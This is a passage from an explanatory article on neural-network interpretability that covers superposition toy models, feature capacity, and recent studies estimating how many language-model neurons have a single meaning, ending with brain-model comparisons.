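| A | Before bias | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| A | After bias and ReLU | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | Before bias | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| A and B | After bias and ReLU | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | Before bias | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| A and C | After bias and ReLU | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With A alone, only the true feature is left. Its reading of 0.69 is too low, but the network can correct that by lengthening all the directions by about 20% and increasing the bias in proportion. It cannot avoid losing features that are below 31% of full strength.

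Two neighbours can be active together without harm. But when A and C are both active, the network outputs B, which isn't present, instead of A and C. Five of the ten possible pairs fail this way. Földiák described such "ghost" items in distributed codes.

Whether packing helps therefore depends on how often features are active together. If each of the five features is active 10% of the time, independently of the others, then 20% of the inputs that contain any feature contain two or more. That share falls to 2% if each is active 1% of the time. It rises to 84% if each is active 50% of the time, and the network then does better to represent only two features and read them correctly. Packing seems to suit language, since most features are rare. *Toy Models of Superposition* notes, for example, that most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King.

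The problem looks worse in two dimensions than it would in a real model. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Two random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03. If ten other features are active at full strength, their combined interference on any one reading is usually around 0.1, which a small bias can remove.

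If the two dimensions of the pentagon were two neurons, with A lying along the first, the first neuron would respond to all five features and the second to four of them, so both would be polysemantic. However, the toy network has no activation function (such as a ReLU) on its two compressed numbers, so the pentagon could be rotated by any angle without changing the output. In this respect, the two numbers are more like a transformer's residual stream than its MLP neurons. An MLP applies its activation function to each neuron separately, which can encourage features to line up with individual neurons. Researchers therefore say that the neurons form a privileged basis.

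### Which features get a dimension to themselves

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measured how much of a dimension each feature uses, which they call its capacity. If Wᵢ is the direction of feature i, its capacity is:

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² ÷ sum over all features j of (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. Each feature in the pentagon has a capacity of 1 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), or 0.4, so the five together use up the two dimensions. The total can never be more than the number of dimensions, so once it reaches that limit, one feature can gain capacity only if others lose some.

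Training allocates the network's limited capacity where it reduces the loss most. If each addition of capacity to a feature reduces the loss less than the one before, several features can end up with a fraction of a dimension each, at the point where a little more capacity would reduce the loss equally for all of them. A feature that would still reduce the loss by more than that amount after receiving a full dimension keeps the dimension to itself, while a feature that never reaches that amount gets nothing. If each addition reduces the loss more than the one before, sharing a dimension never helps, and every feature gets a full dimension or nothing.

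Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a network that has to add up the squares of its inputs, each multiplied by an importance v. The answer depends on the kurtosis k of the features, which is high when a feature is usually near zero and occasionally large. For k above 3, the value for a bell curve, there is a cut-off λ such that:

- the network gives a feature its own dimension if v is above λ;
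- it makes the feature share if v is between 2λ ÷ (k − 1) and λ;
- it drops the feature if v is lower still.

A feature that is present in one input out of 21, always at the same size but with a random sign, has a kurtosis of 21. At that kurtosis, features share a neuron if their importance is between a tenth of the cut-off and the cut-off. Features with a kurtosis of 3 or less don't share.

The formula also gives a feature its own dimension if it is important enough compared with a large number of equally important others. With 10,000 features and 1,000 dimensions, being about ten times as important as each of the others is enough, however rare the features are.

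This is discouraging for auditors, because importance here means importance for the training task. Nerve agents, for example, rarely come up in ordinary text, so representing them would do little to improve predictions overall. If real models follow this pattern, such concepts are more likely than common ones to share neurons, even though auditors care about them more.

### Equally good networks with different neurons

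The budget argument is about the best possible network, but there may be several equally good networks that training could produce. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) looked for such cases in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*. They made up 512 features, each active in one input out of 64, and mixed them at random into 64 numbers. They then trained a network with 1,024 neurons to recover the original features. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response when they presented the features one at a time.

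Changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, greatly changed the neurons but not the final loss. At low rates, many neurons were polysemantic. At the highest rate in this comparison, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the other four had neurons that were nearly monosemantic.

The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, probably because a negative bias filters out interference, as it does in the pentagon. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started training with all the biases near −1. No neuron is active at that point, so the network can't learn. To fix this, they let the biases shrink slowly towards zero until neurons began to respond, and they turned the shrinking off for the second half of training. The networks then became highly monosemantic at every learning rate the researchers tried, with about the same loss as before.

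A small group of mixed neurons remained, 65 when the input had 64 numbers and 33 when it had 32. Together they made a general adjustment to the network's confidence in its output. Although this joint function was simple, anyone labelling the neurons one by one would have found them meaningless.

The result was less clear when there were fewer neurons. With 256 to 512 neurons, the more monosemantic networks did slightly worse than the others. With more than 512, enough for at least one per feature, they did slightly better. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively concluded that mixing concepts is how a network compensates for having too few neurons for its task.

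Adding neurons raised the number of monosemantic ones, but every extra neuron requires more computation. Removing connections at random to save some of that computation increased the loss so much that an ordinary network did better for the same amount of computation. Later sections cover more careful attempts of this kind in large models.

Making features more common had seemingly opposite effects in two studies. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, it led networks to pack features together less. When Jermyn and colleagues did it, neurons became more mixed, and almost no monosemantic neurons were left once an average input contained about 128 active features. The results differ because Jermyn's networks received inputs that were already compressed into 64 numbers. With 128 features active at once, no network could recover each of them exactly, so training found rough approximations that used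 most neurons for most features. A network that compresses the features itself can drop some of them instead.

### Mixed neurons without a shortage

A polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence of superposition. Features can each have a whole dimension to themselves, with directions at right angles to each other, and still not line up with the neurons, as in the two-neuron example in the first section. Scherlis and colleagues' formula does not measure this misalignment, because rotating all the directions together leaves every feature's capacity unchanged.

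Some calculations also need mixed neurons. A network with no multiplication built in can compute xy as (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4. Some of its neurons then respond to the sum or the difference of x and y, so to a researcher who varies one input at a time, they will seem to respond to two unrelated things.

A network's random initial weights can also produce polysemantic neurons, even when there are enough neurons for every feature. Lecomte and colleagues showed this in 2024, in work cited by *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025). If a neuron happens to start out close to two features, training may leave it representing both.

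Some neurons may only look polysemantic. A person who had never heard of acidity would be puzzled by a neuron that responded to vinegar, lemon juice and car batteries. Cammarata similarly argues that, in real models, most apparent mixtures are groupings of related things.

The right remedy depends on which explanation applies. Adding neurons would help if the network had too few, but might do nothing if the mixing came from an unlucky starting point. Better labels would be enough for the acidity neuron.

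### Is superposition in the neurons at all?

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, accepts that something like superposition occurs in the residual stream but doubts that it occurs in the MLP neurons. She is referring to well-trained models near full capacity, since a model with spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything.

Part of her case is that the residual stream needs compression much more. The smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each, and all 36,864 neurons write to the same 768-dimensional stream.

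Her other main reason is noise. If only the stream is crowded, each neuron has to filter some interference out of its input. If the neurons are also shared, they add errors of their own, which carry into the next layer. Linsefors had studied this problem in toy models that run many small circuits on one shared set of neurons. In *Circuits in Superposition 2*, the largest source of error is signals from active circuits leaking into circuits that should be idle. The error calculations in a follow-up, *Rotations in Superposition*, rely on no two circuits sharing more than one neuron. A network could use some neurons to correct errors, but Linsefors thinks this probably wouldn't be worth it.

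She also cites a result from VPD, a method from the interpretability company Goodfire that splits a model's weights into separate parts. VPD found fewer working parts in the MLPs than there are MLP neurons. This is suggestive, though it depends on VPD having found all the parts.

Mathematicians have shown that sharing neurons between concepts can work in principle. Given m features, a single layer can approximately compute whether both features in each possible pair are active, using a number of neurons that grows roughly as m^(2/3). For large m, that is far fewer than one neuron per pair. But the proof shows only that suitable weights exist, and training might never find them.

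One apparent example of a network learning to compute more functions than it has neurons has not held up well. A toy model from 2025 seemed to compute 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, and it did better than it could have by computing 50 of them and ignoring the rest. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced this advantage to an unintended mixing of the inputs in the answers the model was trained on. When the researchers removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared.

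A language model can know more facts than it has neurons without superposition, because it could store each fact as a combination of single-meaning neurons, like the robin network in the first section.

Even if Linsefors is right, the connections between neurons would still be a problem for an auditor. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that two parts of a model may appear strongly connected just because both use the same crowded stream. Such a connection may be useless or even slightly harmful. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, many of the connections between features went unused over millions of tokens because the two features were never active together. The toy models would suggest this, since overlap does the least harm between such features. An auditor might therefore label every neuron correctly and still misunderstand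 how they work together.

### Neurons that specialise

Some recent experiments suggest that training can push neurons towards single meanings. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the data fall into separate groups, each with its own rule.

The experiment used 25 clusters of inputs, each input a list of 60 numbers. The first 25 numbers show which cluster the input belongs to: the number in that cluster's position is close to 1 and the others are close to 0. Each of the next 25 numbers matters for one cluster only. For an input from cluster 7, only the seventh of these 25 numbers affects the right answer. The last ten numbers are always irrelevant. The network had one layer of 4,096 neurons and received no cluster labels or other explicit information that the clusters existed.

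The researchers gave each neuron two scores. The specialisation score measures how closely the neuron's weights match the two numbers that matter for a single cluster. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and a neuron counts as specialised at 0.9 or above. The monosemanticity score is the share of the neuron's mean squared activity that comes from its own cluster. A neuron that responded equally to all 25 clusters would score 0.04.

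They compared four activation functions. ReLU and its smoother version, GELU, apply a fixed curve to one number. In ReGLU and SwiGLU, each neuron computes two numbers and multiplies them, so that one gates the other. Many modern language models use SwiGLU. The last column below is the product of the two columns before it.

| Activation function | Active neurons | Specialised | Of those, over half of activity from own cluster | Both, as a share of active neurons |
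|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 16% | 66% | 10% |
| GELU | 431 | 78% | 46% | 36% |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44% | 96% | 42% |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 58% | 72% | 41% |

This specialisation is far above chance. When Abedsoltan and colleagues randomised the directions of the neurons' weights, almost no neurons counted as specialised. Specialisation also persisted when the clusters' directions were no longer at right angles to each other.

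Single-meaning neurons can also help a network learn more efficiently, apart from any help they give people trying to interpret it. Methods that look for one small set of directions that matter for all the data did about as well as the networks when the data had one or two clusters, but fell behind as the number of clusters grew. In a simplified setting, the researchers proved that a network can learn the task from a number of examples that grows as a fixed power of the number of clusters, while the single-set methods need many more.

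However, the experiment does not test what happens when neurons are scarce. The network had 4,096 neurons for 25 well-separated clusters, and every input belonged to exactly one cluster, whereas a real sentence can be about chemistry, in French and sarcastic at once. The threshold for the monosemanticity column is also low, since a neuron can pass it while almost half of its activity comes from other clusters. With each of the four activation functions, most active neurons did not pass both tests, which fits the view that mixing has causes other than a shortage of neurons.

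### What the theories predict for wider models

If superposition is the main cause of mixing, adding neurons will reduce it only slowly. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, when features greatly outnumbered dimensions, doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features the network stored, so they were as crowded as before. Crowding would end only when the network's width approached the number of features worth storing, and nobody knows that number for language.

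When features differ in importance, Scherlis and colleagues' formula predicts that extra dimensions lower the cut-off, so some features that used to share get a dimension of their own, while others that the network used to drop now share dimensions. A wider model would then have more single-concept units but also new mixed ones for rarer concepts. Jermyn and colleagues found in their experiments that the number of monosemantic neurons kept rising with width, but their proportion of all neurons was highest when there was one neuron for each feature. They suspect that longer training would have raised the proportion in the widest networks.

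Linsefors expects MLP neurons to be free of superposition at any width, and thinks extra width would mainly make the residual stream less crowded. If neurons mix concepts because of how the network was initialized, widening it may not prevent the mixing. The clustered-data experiments suggest that the structure of the data and the activation function matter as well as the number of neurons.

Measurements of real models do not yet settle the question. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model needs for each token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, as one would expect if neurons specialise more as models grow. But the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Both results are also compatible with superposition,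 because a neuron that matters for fewer tokens can still represent several concepts. To tell the theories apart, researchers have to find out what the neurons respond to.

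## How many neurons in today's language models have a single meaning?

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI could find a clear meaning for fewer than 2% of the neurons they examined in a language model. In October 2026, one of those researchers estimated that about 90% of neuron poles in a much newer model have one main function. A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. Newer models may well be easier to interpret, but the two estimates also rest on different tools and different ideas of what counts as a single meaning.

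### The low counts of 2023

The OpenAI project used one language model to write descriptions of another's neurons. Cammarata, who started the project, recalls that about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. In the same year, Bricken and colleagues rated neurons in their one-layer transformer on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater had no hypothesis about what it stood for.

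Some neurons in GPT-2 models have clear meanings. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compared neuron activations over 100 million tokens of text in five networks trained from different random starting weights. Between 1% and 5% of neurons had counterparts in the other networks that were consistently active on the same inputs, and these neurons usually had clear interpretations. Some had functions other than detecting a topic, such as changing how certain the model was about the next token. The share of neurons with a clear meaning could be higher than 1–5%, because a neuron that appears in only one of the five networks could still have one.

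*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* examined AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Explanations based on its neurons were less complete and harder to understand than explanations based on principal components, the directions along which the network's activity varies most. Results like these led many researchers to give up on neurons and train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead.

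### Circuits of about a hundred neurons

Neurons got a reputation for being hard to interpret partly because researchers measured the wrong numbers. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons with SAEs used the output of an MLP block, the numbers it adds to the residual stream. Unlike the neurons (the block's hidden units), those numbers don't each pass through an activation function, so little in training pushes each one to have its own meaning.

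To compare the options, Arora and colleagues used a grammar test. After "The parents", a model should prefer "are" to "is". Its preference, m, is its score for the right verb form minus its score for the wrong one. The researchers looked for a small circuit of neurons that would preserve this preference while every neuron outside the circuit was stuck at its average activation. They measured success as:

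faithfulness = (m with only the circuit working − m with nothing working) ÷ (m of the whole model − m with nothing working)

A perfect circuit scores 1. The researchers also did the reverse, disabling the circuit and leaving the rest of the model working. The same ratio should then be 0. If it isn't, some neurons outside the circuit can do the job too.

There are far too many possible circuits to try them all, so the researchers gave each neuron a score and kept the highest scorers:

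score = (activation after "The parents" − activation after "The parent") × effect on m of a small change in the activation

They estimated the second factor with RelP, which holds the model's nonlinear steps fixed at the values they take for that sentence. For each of four sentence types, they chose the neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested the resulting circuit on 40 new pairs in the unsimplified model.

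In Llama 3.1 8B, using hidden units instead of block outputs made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With RelP, about 100 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave near-perfect scores on both tests. Circuits made of SAE features were no smaller, and they leave part of the computation unexplained because an SAE reproduces the model's activity imperfectly.

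A small circuit doesn't show that its neurons have single meanings, because the same 200 neurons could do unrelated things in other texts. Another experiment by Arora and colleagues comes closer to testing meaning. They asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Their method found 257 neurons that contributed strongly to the answer. They picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: capitals, states, Dallas, Texas, saying a capital and saying Austin.

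They then turned each group up or down to see whether its effect matched its name. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state. All six groups except the one for states changed the model's top answer. Changing the activation of a single neuron, described as the word "is" in references to state capitals, also switched the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

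The 23 neurons are 9% of the 257, and the researchers chose them for their clear descriptions, so we cannot estimate from this experiment what share of neurons are readable. Some of the 23 also fit their group names poorly. One of the two neurons in the Dallas group mainly responds to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un".

### The 90% estimate

Cammarata, who is now at Goodfire, bases his estimate on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for models of up to trillions of parameters.

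It makes sense to label a neuron's two poles separately, because they have opposite effects, one adding a vector and the other subtracting it, and different texts may trigger them. In some neurons, only one pole has much effect, such as the negative pole of the "John" neuron described in the first section.

However, the 90% figure counts poles rather than neurons. A neuron that stood for Colorado when positive and for tax law when negative would count as two poles with one job each. An auditor could work with such a neuron, since the sign is easy to see, but would need two labels for it. Cammarata also doesn't understand 2–4% of poles. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and so about 3.3 million poles, which makes that share roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles. An auditor who wanted to show that the model lacked some dangerous tendency would have to deal with all of them.

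Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron that detects one thing comes during training to detect related things, and then things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the trained neuron would find that it responds to both "iy" and "do it yourself", which seem unrelated.

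Superposition tends to put concepts in the same neuron if they rarely occur together, so an auditor who found one of a neuron's meanings could infer little about the others. If each meaning instead grew out of an earlier one, the auditor would know roughly where to look for the rest.

This explanation is risky because people are good at finding a connection between almost any two things. Watching a neuron during training helps, because it shows the intermediate step ("diy"). A stricter test would give raters pairs of meanings, some from the same neuron and some from different neurons, without telling them which were which. If raters saw a connection nearly as often in the pairs from different neurons, calling a neuron's meanings "related" would not mean much.

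### A second look at an old image model

Much of the original case for superposition came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Cammarata helped study in the 2010s. Its best-known polysemantic neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the neuron was detecting a V shape that both share.

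Cammarata has also changed his mind about a circuit he found with his colleague Chris Olah in 2019. The circuit seemed to spread a car feature across several dog neurons, and they presented it as evidence that networks store concepts in unrelated neurons for later layers to read. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit that would show this kind of storage.

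Cammarata's retraining experiment is better evidence than either of these reinterpretations. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original network were easy to interpret. He retrained the network with later architectural improvements from other researchers that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. He now finds 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. If the mixing had come simply from having too few neurons for the number of concepts, better architecture alone should not have removed it.

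He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size. The smaller ones had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. Real concepts overlap and nest, so a network with too few neurons can represent them in less detail instead of mixing cars with dogs. Toy models of superposition mostly leave out this possibility because their artificial features are unrelated to each other. A network that must store five such features in two dimensions has no broader concept like "car" to use instead.

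It is less clear how far this applies to language. An image classifier has to distinguish a limited set of objects, while a language model benefits from memorizing names, dates, idioms and programming interfaces, many of which don't fit into useful broader categories. For example, a neuron for "surnames" would help little in predicting a particular surname.

*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and thought it did not make the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Both commented in October, before Cammarata's colleagues published their measurements. Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis and says that some readers have taken it too far.

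### Testing the descriptions

Three weeks later, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published measurements of a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. The model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks, called experts. The researchers tested whether individual neurons have identifiable roles, whether those roles are few enough to describe, and whether the descriptions can predict what a neuron will do.

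They first tested how much of the neurons' activity matters. In each layer, the experts that the router chooses for a token contain 4,096 neurons in total. The researchers kept the 320 most strongly active and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. If the loss had been 2 in natural-log units, the probability the model gave the correct token would have fallen by about 6% on average. Most weak activations therefore matter little for ordinary text. A neuron has most of its influence when its activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd percentile of its own values.

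Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons had driven each of a neuron's strong activations and which later neurons it affected, and they grouped similar patterns into "modes". They judged a neuron's meaning by its role in the model, so two passages about different subjects can belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same part in both. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for the overwhelming share of their causal effect.

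The exceptions include a neuron that usually responds to Colorado but occasionally to tornadoes, perhaps because the two words look alike. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. In one of the researchers' checks, a judge model used only the description to distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test. Random passages rarely mention Colorado, so a description as loose as "American states" would probably do almost as well as "Colorado". Distinguishing passages about Colorado from passages about Utah would be a better test of precision.

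The descriptions also let a model write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions identify what the neurons respond to most, but the neurons may also respond more weakly to other things.

In the most demanding check, the researchers used a neuron's description to simulate its activity token by token. Removing a neuron makes the model's predictions worse, and the simulated activity repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. A description that named only the right topic would do poorly on this test, because it would not specify which words activate the neuron or how strongly. But the result covers only strong activations.

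### Larger models use more neurons per token

The 92.2% figure leaves out the "shared expert", a part of the model that processes every token. Tigges and colleagues did not remove any of its neurons. inneratom-ai calculates that, when the shared expert is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, compared with the 7.8% implied by the headline figure. The rule keeps slightly more neurons than necessary, because it protects every neuron in the shared expert, however weak. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, keeping 12% was enough to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. The correction is substantial, but the model can still do without nearly nine-tenths of its active neurons on a typical token.

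The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends mostly computer code to one expert, a neuron there will respond mostly to code whatever its weights are, because it rarely receives anything else. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens the router had sent them. When a standard clustering method sorted the same tokens in place of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity came from the sorting. inneratom-ai has not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being processed.

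To see how the results changed with size, inneratom-ai tested 23 models, 17 of which were dense, meaning they had no router. In all four dense families, larger models needed more neurons per token but a smaller share of their total, as the previous section described for Gemma 3.

| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
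| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers don't conflict with the 200-neuron circuit that Arora and colleagues found, because the two tests were different. Arora and colleagues tested only whether the circuit could choose between two verb forms, and they held the neurons outside it at their average activations. inneratom-ai set the discarded neurons to zero and required the model to predict ordinary text almost as well as before, which involves grammar, topic, tone, spelling and facts together.

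The title *LLMs are not already clean* overstates the study's data, which don't rule out that all 286,000 neurons have one clear meaning each. Even if they do, a full explanation of a single token would consist of 286,000 labels, which nobody could read without a way to group them. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study that will test Cammarata's 90% figure directly.

### Judging a neuron by what it adds

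The estimates by Cammarata and the OpenAI project depend mainly on what activates a neuron. Shone and Dunlap instead examined what each neuron contributes to the model's output, and they checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once.

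This figure can be low even if many neurons respond to unrelated inputs. The "John" neuron responds to both password cracking and the Gospels, but it adds the same concept each time. An older automated description of when this neuron is active did not mention "John".

Whether the neuron has one meaning therefore depends on what an auditor wants to do with it. To explain why the model wrote "John", the auditor only needs to know what the neuron adds to the output. But if the auditor used the neuron to detect password cracking, it would give false alarms on text about the Bible.

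The 1% is also a share of sampled cases, so it could come from a few neurons that often add two concepts or from many that occasionally do. The first situation would be much easier for an auditor to handle.

Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They were testing a long-standing worry that layers represent the same concept in different ways. If they did, a vector that meant "John" in one layer might mean something else in another, and labels from different layers would not be comparable. The finding doesn't reduce the number of neurons that deal with a concept, but those neurons should be easier to find because an auditor can compare their output vectors directly.

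### How the count depends on the definition

Researchers use at least five tests for whether a neuron has one meaning, according to *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*. They ask whether it responds to a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects a concept, fits a short description, plays a single causal role, or resists being split into smaller parts. A neuron can pass one test and fail another. A neuron that was active for only half of all texts about Paris, and for nothing else, would have coherent inputs but be a poor detector. The "John" neuron plays one causal role, though its inputs don't form a coherent set. Almost any neuron for a general concept would fail the last test, because general concepts can be divided into narrower ones, as dogs can be divided into breeds.

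Even with a single test, the answer depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds most strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Someone who looks only at the strongest activations will find one meaning. If they include the weaker ones, they will still find one if "sea travel in the age of steam" counts as a concept, but at least three if it doesn't.

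Some neurons appear to have extra meanings only because of the tools used to interpret them. The *Titanic* neuron also seemed to have unrelated meanings, but a closer look showed that it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool did not show this because it used only the text before each activation.

Cammarata would rather judge each neuron by its own range of activity than apply one cut-off to them all. When he looked more closely at strong activations in some small samples, about 97% of the neurons were free of arbitrary mixtures. That figure is higher than 90% partly because a neuron with two related jobs would still pass. His approach makes sense for understanding a particular neuron, but other researchers would have trouble reproducing a percentage based on so many separate judgements.

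Researchers can also describe each of a neuron's meanings instead of assuming it has only one. *NeuronScope* (2026) does this by grouping the texts that most strongly activate a neuron by concept and describing each group separately. The modes of Tigges and colleagues serve a similar purpose. An auditor can work with a neuron that has two or three known meanings almost as easily as with a neuron that has one. But any neuron would look readable with enough separate descriptions, so it matters how few are needed and how well they predict new activations.

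Ignoring weak activations is usually justified on the grounds that the average loss barely changes. That reasoning is particularly risky for safety, because a neuron's rare second meaning could matter a great deal and hardly affect the average. Suppose a dangerous behaviour involves one token in 10,000, and removing the weak activations makes the model's loss on those tokens ten times as high. The average loss would rise by only about 0.09%, which is easy to miss within a total rise of 2.9%.

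*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to the Goodfire work, raises a related objection. It notes that researchers took up interpretability because models can behave in new and harmful ways in unexpected situations. Descriptions that work well on ordinary text may work less well in those situations. The texts that worry an auditor most are also the least likely to appear in the sample used to write the labels.

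### Most concepts still involve many neurons

None of the recent work suggests that each concept has its own neuron. In the Dallas experiment, Arora and colleagues put six neurons in the group for capitals, including one specific to English, one that works across languages and one for Washington, D.C. They put four more in the group for saying a capital. Shone and Dunlap found that single facts are also spread over many neurons. In both cases, many of the neurons were readable and related to the subject, so the evidence for one meaning per neuron is much stronger than the evidence for one neuron per concept.

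*Media Monitor* also reports a response from Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who put the share of a leading model's computation that anyone understands at under 0.01%. This could be true even if 90% of neuron poles have one main job, because labeling neurons doesn't show how they work together. Cammarata agrees that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question.

In the grammar test, Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons were enough to choose the right verb. They also tried to identify the connections that mattered. They started with the thousand highest-scoring neurons and needed about 100,000 connections among those neurons to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%.

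## Do findings about the brain predict how large models represent concepts?

Brains and large AI models are both networks of simple units that learn from experience, but findings about one apply to the other only where the same pressure shaped both. Sharks and dolphins both have fins because both have to steer through water, but only sharks have gills, because dolphins come up to breathe. We should expect large models to have something like concept cells if those cells solve a problem that the models also face. Otherwise, the cells are little evidence about how models represent concepts.

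### Storing single episodes

People can remember a single event for years. Learning this quickly is risky for a network, because learning something new changes connections that older knowledge also uses. If a network that knows about birds trains only on the fact that penguins can't fly, it may start to make mistakes about robins.

In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed complementary learning systems theory, which holds that the brain solves this with two systems. The hippocampus immediately records each episode in a small set of cells that barely overlaps with the sets for other episodes. The neocortex learns slowly from many interleaved examples and uses overlapping patterns, so what it learns about one bird carries over to others.

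Storing each episode in a small set of cells reduces interference between memories. If each episode activates a random 20 of 1,000 cells, two episodes share 0.4 cells on average, so storing one barely disturbs the other. If each activates a random 500, they share 250 on average, so storing the second episode changes connections on half the cells that hold the first.

The theory explains why so few cells in the hippocampus are active at once, but not why a concept cell responds to the same person on different occasions. Keeping episodes apart would require different cells for breakfast and dinner with the same friend. Some hippocampal cells behave more like this. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, cite rodent cells that respond to a particular combination of place and sensory cue, which may help the animals form new memories quickly.

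A language model in training is more like the neocortex in this theory, because it reads text in shuffled order and changes its weights slightly at each step. It also has to remember a name it read a moment ago, but attention handles this by keeping a separate record for every token, which the model can use when it processes later tokens. New tokens don't overwrite the old records, so the MLP neurons don't have to keep episodes apart. The pressure to use separate codes may be stronger for facts that appear only a few times in the training text, since the model has few chances to learn them. Otherwise, this theory gives more reason to expect overlapping codes in a language model than separate ones like those in the hippocampus.

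### Reading out combinations

A network that judges whether a remark is negative might have one unit for the word "bad" and one for the word "not". "Bad" and "not good" are negative, while "good" and "not bad" are not. A remark is therefore negative when exactly one of the two units is on.

A neuron with a linear readout multiplies each unit's activity by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Given one unit for "bad" and one for "not", it cannot correctly judge which phrases are negative, whatever the weights. "Good" turns on neither unit, so its total is zero, and the threshold must be at least zero to avoid classing it as negative. "Bad" and "not good" each turn on one unit, so each unit's weighted activity must exceed the threshold alone. "Not bad" turns on both units, so its total is even higher and the neuron wrongly classes it as negative.

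A third unit that is on only when both words are present solves the problem. With the weights below, any threshold between 0 and 1 works.

| Remark | "Bad" unit | "Not" unit | Unit for both | Bad + not − 2 × both | Negative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| bad | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| not good | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| not bad | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

The third unit's response to two things together is not the sum of its responses to each, a property neuroscientists call nonlinear mixed selectivity. A unit that only added the other two units' responses would not help, because the reading neuron can already add them.

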